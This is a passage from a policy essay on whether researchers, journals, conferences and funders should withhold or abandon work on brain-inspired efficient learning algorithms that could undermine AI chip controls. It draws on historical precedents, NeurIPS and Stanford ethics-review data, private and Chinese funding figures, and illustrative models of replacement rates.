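| Fission, 1939–1940 | Perhaps a dozen | High; weeks | High once war began | Low at the time | First appeal failed; later secrecy held |
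| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Dozens | High | Easy to imagine, but uncertain | Low, then high | Pause held until there were rules |
| Mirror life, 2024 | A handful | Low; years of laboratory work | High | Low | Restraint has held so far |
| Cryptography, about 1980 | A few dozen people | Medium; 4 to 16 years for two secret methods | High to the NSA, lower to authors | Low but rising | Most authors could publish freely |
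| Cryptography, 2026 | At least three companies | High; two found weaknesses separately | High | Low for attacks | Secrecy, and reports of a pause |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Many | High; six months | Low | Moderate | Full release after nine months |
| Brain-inspired learning | Probably hundreds | Unknown at first, high after a demonstration | Low | Very high | None yet |

Scientists seem much more willing to withhold results when they can see the harm. Joliot-Curie refused to do so in peacetime, but British and American physicists accepted much stricter secrecy once they feared losing a war. People can also easily picture a germ that nothing kills. A theory of the cortex looks harmless, and if Byrnes is right, programs based on it will look useless until shortly before they become dangerous.

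The commercial incentives also differ. Nobody was about to make a fortune from mirror bacteria, whereas a company that could train a leading model for a thousandth of the usual cost would have an enormous advantage. In these respects, brain-inspired learning research is very different from mirror life research and fairly similar to the methods that AI companies already keep secret from one another. A company that found an efficient algorithm would probably use it and keep it secret.

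### What secrecy and abstention would each achieve

That secrecy would partly protect chip controls, because thousands of people who might have used a published algorithm on cheap hardware wouldn't have it. But the controls would no longer restrain the company itself. It could train a far more capable model than its rivals could within the same legal limit, and an inspector who counted its chips and its operations would see nothing unusual.

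The algorithm would also be harder to keep secret than a trained model. A thief has to copy about a terabyte to steal a leading model, but an employee can remember an algorithm. If 20 people understand it and each has a 5% chance a year of taking it elsewhere, the chance that all 20 keep it secret for a year is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With five people it is 77%, though five may not be enough to build much with it.

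IBM's secret probably lasted so long partly because few outsiders knew there was anything to find. To keep a similar secret, an AI company would have to hide both the method and how well it worked, which would mean giving up most of the profit. If the company sold products built with the method, its rivals would know that an efficient method existed and would look much harder for it.

Even a complete leak about nuclear weapons did less damage than a leak of an efficient learning algorithm could. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, describes how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania tried in autumn 1945 to work out for themselves how the atomic bomb worked and publish the details. Former Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept." But a country that knew the physics still needed huge factories to make the uranium or plutonium, which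 governments could watch for, whereas someone who learned an efficient algorithm would need only fairly ordinary chips.

Giving up a line of work avoids the problems of theft and unequal advantage, but it requires more agreement. In 1974 and 2024, the people who asked others to stop could say precisely which experiments they meant. The mirror-life group could also ask researchers to stop many steps before a living cell, since each missing part takes a skilled laboratory years to make. With brain-inspired AI, people want to avoid finding the method itself, and the steps between a promising theory and a working program may be few and easy.

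A request to stop would also be more convincing from researchers who had something to lose by stopping. Cohen and Boyer could have used their own technique, and Adamala had wanted to build a mirror cell. All three had plenty of other interesting work to do. A theorist of the cortex would too, if funders offered good money for research on innate drives. So far, the most detailed warning about the cortex has come from Byrnes, who works on AI safety, while Dileep George and others who know how to build such systems have mostly kept building them.

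## How conferences and journals have screened risky papers

An editor or reviewer might hold back a result that the researchers won't. Almost every academic wants to publish, so review can influence people who have no grant to lose. But by the time a paper is reviewed, the researchers have finished the work and know how to repeat it.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could evolve to spread this way among mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish the papers.

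That autumn the board recommended publishing the main conclusions without the details that would help someone recreate the viruses. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, it voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't soon enable anyone to make a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne. They thought health officials could use the results to watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses, and that secrecy might damage cooperation with countries where bird flu circulates. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper contained enough information for near-term misuse, and doubted that existing surveillance was good enough to benefit much from it. The World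 Health Organization had already advised publishing both papers in full, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

Another problem with leaving out the details was that nobody had a secure way to share them with only the health officials who needed them.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, after more than four months of debate (BioCentury's *H5N1 transmissibility paper published* (2012)). *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had made him apply for an export licence. The review delayed both papers by months but kept little out of them.

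Even that delay depended on how biologists published at the time. Few posted preprints, which are papers put online before journal review, and the main preprint site for biology didn't open until 2013. Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in September 2011, but the full methods were still unpublished when the board met.

### Dual-use rules at journals

In 2003 the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and other journals jointly stated that a paper's potential harm may sometimes outweigh its benefit to society, and that an editor should then have it changed or decline to publish it. *Nature* and its sister journals, including *Nature Neuroscience*, have since had life-science authors state on a form whether misuse of their work could threaten public health, national security, crops and livestock, ecosystems or any other significant area. Authors also report whether they did certain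 experiments, such as making a vaccine ineffective. Editors at *Science* can send papers that raise security concerns to outside experts.

These rules come from biosecurity, and the *Nature* form doesn't name AI capability as a concern. An author could report a learning algorithm under "any other significant area", but few theorists of the cortex would think to. NSABB's definition of worrying research would also exclude most such theories, because it covers only knowledge that others could directly misapply. Before a theory of the cortex could harm anyone, someone would have to turn it into a program and train that program, and that person might have good intentions.

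### From impact statements to a checklist at NeurIPS

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring every paper to carry a statement on the work's broader impact, including possible harm. Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing problematic data. It received 9,467 submissions in 2020, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), so it rejected about one in 2,400 on ethical grounds.

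Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. In about 10% of all papers and 25% of theory papers, the authors wrote in effect that the question didn't apply to their work. A crude count of words suggested that authors wrote more about benefits than harms. In a separate survey, most authors said they had spent less than two hours on the statement.

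The most common concerns included privacy, bias and robustness. The longest statement by far, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. That paper helped persuade companies to build much larger models, arguably its biggest effect on society. An author could write a thorough statement without considering that kind of effect.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors indicated whether they had discussed possible harm. Under the checklist's guidance, authors didn't need to mention that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks could help people train deepfake generators faster. An efficient learning algorithm would be generic in the same way, so its discoverers could have followed the guidance without mentioning any danger.

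*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions for ethical concerns and that the conference rejected one on those grounds. To test how consistent reviewing was, two committees independently assessed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If one committee flagged a paper, the other had only about a 13% chance of flagging it too.

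Many flags were also mistaken. In about a third of the cases that two ethics reviewers examined, neither found an ethical problem. Reviewers missed other papers on topics such as surveillance, which the organisers had to find by keyword search. A similar search for brain research would be manageable, since only 69 of the papers accepted in 2020 had neuroscience or cognitive science as their main subject. But an efficient learning algorithm could just as easily be among the 829 papers on algorithms or deep learning.

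NeurIPS adopted a code of ethics in 2023, and reviewers flagged 502 of that year's 13,321 submissions (NeurIPS, 2023). Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors must still complete the checklist but don't need a separate section on impact. Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but can't reject it, though the chairs may in extreme cases. The code covers safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception, the environment, human rights and bias. The safety clause includes foreseeable side effects and misuse, so a reviewer could stretch it to cover an efficient algorithm. But the code doesn't list AI capability as a risk, and an algorithm that used less electricity would look good under the environmental clause.

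A flag may change little even when a conference turns the paper down. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, makes all its submissions and reviews public. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) traced 446 papers that received an ethics flag there, were rejected or withdrawn, and later appeared publicly in a new version. In 217 cases the authors changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they mainly changed the wording. They changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases, or 17%. The study couldn't count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Some authors may also have been right to change nothing, given how many flags turned out to be mistaken at NeurIPS.

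### Stanford's review before funding

University ethics boards review projects before they begin, but under US rules their job is to protect the people who take part in a study. They are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn.

Stanford University set up a different kind of board, the Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe its first year. Applicants to a large AI grant programme at the university had to write a short statement of their project's risks to society and how they would reduce those risks. After the programme chose the projects it wanted to fund, at least two academics from different fields read each statement. The programme released the money only when the review was complete.

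The board considered 41 proposals and asked for further responses on 16, including all six large ones. It eventually supported all 41. One team wanted to build sensors to detect stress at work. It warned in its statement that employers or repressive governments might use them for surveillance, but it proposed no specific safeguards. The panel asked for design features that would address the risk, and the researchers agreed to explain the design's privacy protections in every paper they published about it.

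Researchers mostly liked the process. Of the 23 who answered a survey, 58% said it had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, though some whose proposals had passed straight away would do so only if required. Several wanted more specific questions, and one complained that the board hadn't helped them judge how serious a concern was.

These results probably make the review look a little better than it was, since the people who ran it also wrote the evaluation and a few applicants had chosen the programme because of it. Only four of the 16 grantees interviewed could name something concrete they had changed, though six others expected the review to affect their work later. One researcher couldn't act on the panel's advice because the team had already collected its data.

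### A paper that learns from 100 times less data

Suppose a NeurIPS reviewer receives a paper about a learning rule inspired by the cortex. An ordinary network needs 60,000 images to learn to recognise handwritten characters, and the new rule reaches the same accuracy with 600.

The reviewer should first find out how much computation the rule uses. If the ordinary network goes through its 60,000 images ten times, at one unit of computation per image each time, it uses 600,000 units. The new rule might go through its 600 images 50 times and use 20 units per image each time, because the network has to settle into a stable state. That also comes to 600,000 units, so the method would do nothing to weaken chip controls. If it needed only five passes, it would use 60,000 units, a tenth as much.

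A reviewer could check a claimed saving in an evening if the authors supplied their code, but finding out whether it would hold in a large model could take weeks and a great deal of money. The precedents are mostly reassuring. In 2017, *Science* published Dileep George's vision system, which learned to read distorted text from 300 times less data, yet nine years later companies still train their models on trillions of words.

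False alarms would therefore be common. Suppose that one in 1,000 papers like this contains a major part of an efficient learning algorithm, and reviewers flag 80% of the important papers and 10% of the others. They would flag about 125 other papers for every important one they flagged.

Under current policies, the conference would almost certainly publish the paper in full. That would be reasonable if the learning rule reduced only the amount of data needed. If it also reduced the computation needed, everyone would find out at once, and companies could try it in larger models before safety researchers had examined it.

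The conference could instead delay publication for six months while a trusted group tested the rule in a bigger model. But NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints before or during review, and most have good reason to, because a preprint shows who had an idea first. The paper may well have been online for weeks by the time the reviewer reads it.

Leaving out the code would achieve little, because a programmer or an AI system could rewrite it from the equations. The authors could leave out the equations too, but then nobody could check the result, and NeurIPS expects papers to include enough information for others to reproduce their results. If the authors had already posted the code with a preprint, removing it from the conference version would achieve nothing.

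Referring the paper to experts would help if a suitable body existed to receive it. NeurIPS requires confidentiality, so the reviewer can't discuss the submission with outsiders but can flag it for ethics review. According to the NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers, each one handles up to five papers, and this year's main review period lasted two weeks. Ethics reviewers could comment on the risk but would have little time to test it. A body like NSABB might have more time and expertise, but it supported restricting information mainly when someone could directly misuse it to cause significant harm in the near term. A program that recognises handwriting wouldn't meet that standard. Any preprint would also stay online while the experts deliberated, and removing it later wouldn't erase downloaded copies.

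### Whether earlier review would work better

Most of these problems arise because researchers have finished the work, and perhaps posted it, before a conference or journal reviews it. NSABB and Nishi et al. both recommend reviewing research earlier. A funder that had reviewed the handwriting project at the start could have required a capability assessment like the one described earlier as a condition of the grant. The team would then have had to measure computation as well as data, and to pause before posting anything if the saving was large.

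The evidence that early review changes research is only moderately encouraging. In interviews, 25% of Stanford grantees named a concrete change. The closest figure for resubmitted ICLR papers is 17%, though it measures something different. The gap between the two is much smaller than it would be if we used the 58% from Stanford's survey.

An early panel could also miss the danger. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the concerns that Stanford's applicants and panellists raised into 14 categories, and none was about making AI more capable or cheaper to train. A funder could fix this by asking each applicant how much computation the method would save if it worked, which would also give researchers the more specific questions they wanted. The panel still couldn't know which projects would succeed, so it would have to attach the same conditions to many that failed, though for most of them this would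 mean a few extra measurements.

The bigger limitation is that a panel would never see many projects. Suppose that participating funders review the projects behind 40% of dangerous results, that the panel attaches conditions to half of these, and that 80% of the teams comply. Early review would then hold back 16% of dangerous results. Suppose also that reviewers at publication flag 13% of dangerous papers, in line with the NeurIPS experiment, and that 20% of authors haven't posted a preprint. Even if the conference stopped every flagged paper that wasn't already public, it would hold back less than 3% of dangerous papers.

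But a theorist with a laptop may not need a grant. If only 10% of dangerous results came from projects that a funder reviewed, early review would hold back 4% of dangerous results, which is hardly better than review at publication. Universities could cover more projects by requiring an assessment for any that use their computers. Some companies, including Microsoft and DeepMind, also review projects internally, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). A company's reviewers might recognise an efficient algorithm sooner than anyone else, but their employer would have a strong incentive to use it.

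## Who would carry on if some researchers stopped

Grant conditions, peer review and professional norms mainly affect academics. State laboratories in China and several very wealthy companies are also looking for more efficient ways to learn. The existence of these rivals alone doesn't make restraint pointless. Work they are already doing lowers s, the neuroscience share, because restraint doesn't affect that part of the yearly chance. The replacement rate, r, rises only if rivals do more because somebody else stopped. They might hire the people who stopped, take up the abandoned questions, or reach the same results a little later on their own.

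### Private money

Of the companies in this field, Flourish has the plans closest to what Byrnes fears. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) relays a *Wired* report that the company raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Bezos. Flourish plans to run its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and to study cortical columns, the repeating units that may explain how the cortex works. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Co-founder Thomas Reardon started the project that became Internet Explorer and later earned a doctorate in neuroscience.

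Flourish's stated goal is to save electricity, which needn't mean less computation. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) gives the company's target as 20 to 50 watts and notes that the company hasn't shown a working system. Flourish wants to turn maps of neurons into new algorithms and architectures that run on existing chips, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*. It isn't designing a neuromorphic chip, so if its approach worked, the result might well save computation too.

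Flapping Airplanes, which claims that people are up to a million times more data-efficient than AI, announced $180 million in funding in January 2026, when it was two months old and had 11 staff (TBPN Digest, *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI*, 2026). It raised another $1 billion in October, according to Stanciuc's *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026). It has no product, but plans to eventually sell technology that makes AI cheaper for other companies.

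Flapping Airplanes seems to have widened its goals. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Cahn explained that the investment firm Sequoia Capital had backed the company because AI was being held back by data rather than computation. By October, co-founder Asher Spector was talking about using less of both. Another founder, Aidan Smith, suspects that data-efficient models might be larger than today's and no cheaper to run. Such a model would threaten chip controls only if it also took less computation to train.

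Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, wants to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Sacra's *Core Automation* puts the company's first funding round at $100 million, with money from Nvidia, Spark Capital and Accel. Axios (2026) reported that in August the company was seeking up to $500 million more. The company doesn't describe its approach as brain-inspired, but its plan to automate its own research first matters for r. If AI agents can run most of the experiments, a company needs fewer of the specialists whom restraint would remove from the field.

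Netholabs describes itself as "building general intelligence at biological efficiency". It records the brain activity and behaviour of living animals in detail and plans to train very large models on the recordings. Its listed partners and affiliations include Nvidia's start-up programme, Imperial College London, the Swiss National Science Foundation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives much of its money to reducing risks from AI. So some of this private research depends on people who might listen to an argument for restraint.

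Some of the private money comes from a non-profit, the Astera Institute, which was set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Astera has hired Dileep George from Google DeepMind to lead its work on brain-inspired general AI. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) commits over $1 billion to this work in the coming decade and says the aim is AI that is safe and aligned as well as efficient. Astera (2025) had already promised more than $600 million for neuroscience under Doris Tsao, who is known for working out how the brain represents faces.

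How much these groups will publish is hard to predict. Google has done connectomics for over a decade, and *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* (Jain, 2024) announced the release of its map of a piece of human brain along with a paper in *Science*. But Google doesn't sell brain maps. Flapping Airplanes plans to sell its technology, which gives it a reason to keep the best parts secret. Astera's researchers don't have to publish, earn a profit or look for funding, according to Astera's *Neuro-AI*. This also means that grant reviewers and journal editors can't demand anything of them.

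The table spreads each sum over several years to compare it with the BRAIN Initiative's 2025 budget of $321 million. Astera gave the ten-year period for its own spending. The five-year periods for the companies are guesses, and a start-up may well spend its money faster.

| Source of money | Total | Years | Per year | Share of BRAIN's 2025 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.18 billion | 5 | $236 million | 74% |
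| Astera, both programmes | $1.6 billion | 10 | $160 million | 50% |
| Flourish | $500 million | 5 | $100 million | 31% |
| Core Automation, first round | $100 million | 5 | $20 million | 6% |
| China's brain project | $750 million | 5 | $150 million | 47% |
| BRAIN's theory grants | $65 million | 10 | $6.5 million | 2% |

The four private sources total about $516 million a year, or 1.6 times the BRAIN budget. Much of that will go on chips and salaries, and some on things like better software for Nvidia's processors. If NIH stopped funding theories of the brain, Flourish could replace the money for five years with less than 7% of one funding round (last row).

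Flourish, Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation share some investors. Alphabet's investment arm GV and Lux Capital have both backed Flourish and Flapping Airplanes, and Nvidia has backed Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation. A few investors could therefore ask for a capability assessment before they invest, as a public funder could. They would have little financial reason to, because they are investing in the hope of the same large saving in computation that would trigger a pause.

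### China's programmes

Mu-ming Poo, a leading researcher on synaptic plasticity, did much to shape the Chinese brain project's "one body, two wings" plan, which puts brain-inspired computing alongside medicine. He built up the Chinese Academy of Sciences' neuroscience institute in Shanghai after a career in the United States, where he and Guoqiang Bi showed in 1998 how the timing of two neurons' signals determines whether the connection between them strengthens or weakens. Beijing also has a brain research institute, which opened in 2018.

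The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has goals closer to those of Flapping Airplanes. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020. Zhu thinks that language models rely too much on data, and wants AI that can do many tasks after learning from little data.

China also produces a large share of the relevant papers, although the best figures cover machine learning as a whole. In 2023 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Critical Technology Tracker* attributed about 33% of the most-cited 10% of recent machine-learning papers to China and 18% to the United States. Highly cited papers are a poor guide to who will have the next unusual idea, but they suggest that China has many researchers who could continue work that others abandoned.

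The systems that Chinese laboratories have announced are less impressive than the headlines about them. SpikingBrain got most of its knowledge from a conventional model and recovered only about 90% of that model's performance on standard tests. Its developers reported that, when given a text of four million tokens, the smaller version produced its first word over 100 times faster than the conventional model. Most of this gain comes from not comparing every token with every other, which engineers can do without drawing on the brain. The team simulated the spikes on ordinary chips, so it calculated the energy savings rather than measuring them.

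In August 2025 Zhejiang University presented Darwin Monkey, a computer with more than two billion artificial neurons, and compared its size to that of a macaque's brain. It uses about 2,000 watts. A machine can run a network this large without anyone knowing how to make the network learn like a monkey.

SpikingBrain's developers trained it on chips from the Chinese company MetaX. American export controls make the best chips hard to get in China, so a method that saves computation is worth more to a Chinese laboratory than to an American one with plenty of chips. The controls therefore give Chinese laboratories an extra reason to look for an efficient learning algorithm, which would defeat the controls.

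China has begun to restrict the export of its AI methods. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

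These draft rules would do little to contain an efficient learning algorithm, because the exemption would apply once a Chinese group had described it in a paper. They might slow a company trying to sell an unpublished method abroad, if the method fell within one of the 23 categories. But they give the Chinese government a procedure for asking what a technology is before it leaves the country, and the government could later add questions about training computation.

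### What happens when one group stops

Whether one group should stop alone depends on what the others do next. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two groups are looking for an efficient learning algorithm and each has a 2.5% chance of finding it in any year. The more careful group would test the algorithm thoroughly, so its discovery would have a 20% chance of causing serious harm, compared with 40% for the other group. The table covers the ten years in which governments might finish their chip controls.

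| What happens | Yearly chance (careful, less careful) | Discovery within ten years | Discovery that causes serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 2.5%, 2.5% | 40% | 12.0% |
| The careful group stops and the other carries on as before | 0, 2.5% | 22% | 8.9% |
| The careful group stops and the other does half of its work | 0, 3.75% | 32% | 12.7% |
| The careful group stops and the other misses its ideas | 0, 1.5% | 14% | 5.6% |
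| Both agree to stop, with some cheating | 0.25%, 0.25% | 5% | 1.5% |

When the less careful group replaces half of the abandoned work, stopping makes things slightly worse, because the discovery comes a bit later but the less careful group always makes it. Stopping breaks even at a replacement rate of about 0.4. This result depends entirely on the difference in care. If both groups had a 30% chance of causing harm, stopping would help at any replacement rate below 1.

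It isn't obvious which researchers are the careful ones. University researchers may think harder about misuse, but they'd probably publish the method, whereas a company would probably keep it secret. For someone mainly concerned about chip controls, moving the discovery from a university to a secretive company could be an improvement. Someone more worried about an AI with bad motives might prefer the university, where more people could examine the method.

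Americans often assume that China would be less careful, but the evidence for that is mixed too. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, a court sent him to prison, and China then made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime. But the harm in that case was easy to see, and countries weren't racing to do it first.

In the fourth row, when one group stops, the other slows down because it relied on the first group's published ideas. This describes much of neuroscience fairly well. Flourish's researchers, for example, can use the publicly funded MICrONS map of mouse cortex for free. If public laboratories stopped producing such maps, the company would have to wait until it could make them with its own microscopes. The effect is weaker in machine learning, where the leading companies already keep much of their best work secret.

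Stopping can also make an agreement easier. In the table, a careful group that expects the other to replace half of its work is better off stopping only if this has at least a 6% chance of leading to the agreement in the last row. That is a low threshold, and there is a precedent. President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and most countries signed a treaty against them within a few years. But the Soviet Union broke that treaty, and a few theorists with laptops would be much easier to hide than a factory for growing anthrax.

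A group that has already stopped has less to offer in a negotiation. A group that is still working might do better to promise to stop if named rivals do the same, as some signatories of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA effectively did by asking everyone to pause at once. For brain-inspired AI, a conditional promise from Flourish would influence companies more than an unconditional one from a university department they don't regard as a competitor.

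### Are the specialists replaceable?

People who think restraint is futile can point to how often several people make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples, including calculus and the telephone. If an idea is ready to be found, stopping one researcher delays it only until another finds it. Joliot-Curie's refusal in 1939 shows that a single holdout can defeat a pact. After the 2001 stem cell limits, organising other funding took about three years, whereas the money for brain-inspired AI is already available.

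Lists of simultaneous discoveries are biased because nobody records the ideas that only one person would ever have had. The cortex's algorithm may be such an idea, since nobody has yet extracted it from the 100,000 papers Byrnes mentions.

The deaths of leading scientists give better evidence on how replaceable specialists are. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover, which supports the view that a few people matter a lot. But *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at whole fields and found that they carried on in a new direction after a star's death. People who had never worked with the star published more, and their papers drew on different earlier research and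 were especially likely to become highly cited.

That second result is a bad sign for a policy of delay. If the best-known theorists of the cortex gave up the subject, newcomers might try approaches that the old leaders had discouraged. The comparison with life science is imperfect, since life science has many more researchers than cortical theory, and a subfield with 20 serious people may not have outsiders waiting to get in.

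Investors behave as if rare talent matters. The January round gave Flapping Airplanes over $16 million for each of its 11 staff. Yet Cahn, who has met everyone the company hired, says one of its core beliefs is that AI research is "a domain learnable by anyone that is smart and ambitious". The Spector brothers were 25 and 26. If that belief is right, the company can train replacements for specialists who refuse to join, and talent is a smaller obstacle than these investments suggest.

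The specialists themselves can also move, as George, Poo and Zhu all have. That is the main reason why persuading 20 of the best people to stop could achieve more than refusing grants to 200. A theorist who loses a grant but still wants to understand the cortex can go to Flourish, taking years of unpublished knowledge with them. Someone who has decided that the work is dangerous won't go, and may talk colleagues out of it as well.

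### A range for the replacement rate

The estimates below are judgements that assume a restriction or appeal covering most public and academic research in the United States and Europe, but no companies and nothing in China. The second column is a guess at what share of the covered research's contribution to a discovery comes from each kind of work.

| Work | Share of the contribution | r if funders refuse to pay | r if the specialists choose to stop |
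|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings and maps of the cortex | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Theories and simulations of the cortex | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Machine learning with ideas from the brain | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Weighted average | | 0.8 | 0.63 |

The figure for recordings and maps is higher than the 0.3 to 0.5 estimated from past funding limits, because Flourish and Astera now fund their own laboratory work. Theory takes so little money that almost anyone can continue it, unless the people who are good at it don't want to. Few machine-learning researchers would notice if neuroscientists stopped.

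A reasonable range for r is 0.6 to 0.9, with 0.8 as the best guess for limits on funding. With λ at 0.05 and s at 0.1, an r of 0.8 would lengthen the average wait for an efficient algorithm by about five months, compared with ten months at 0.6 and less than three at 0.9. A highly publicized ban could raise r to 0.9 or higher. Persuasion could lower it towards 0.6, but only for the people persuaded, so s would also shrink. Getting r much below 0.5 would require restraint by the main companies and China, and even then AI agents of the kind Core Automation wants to build could do some of the abandoned work.
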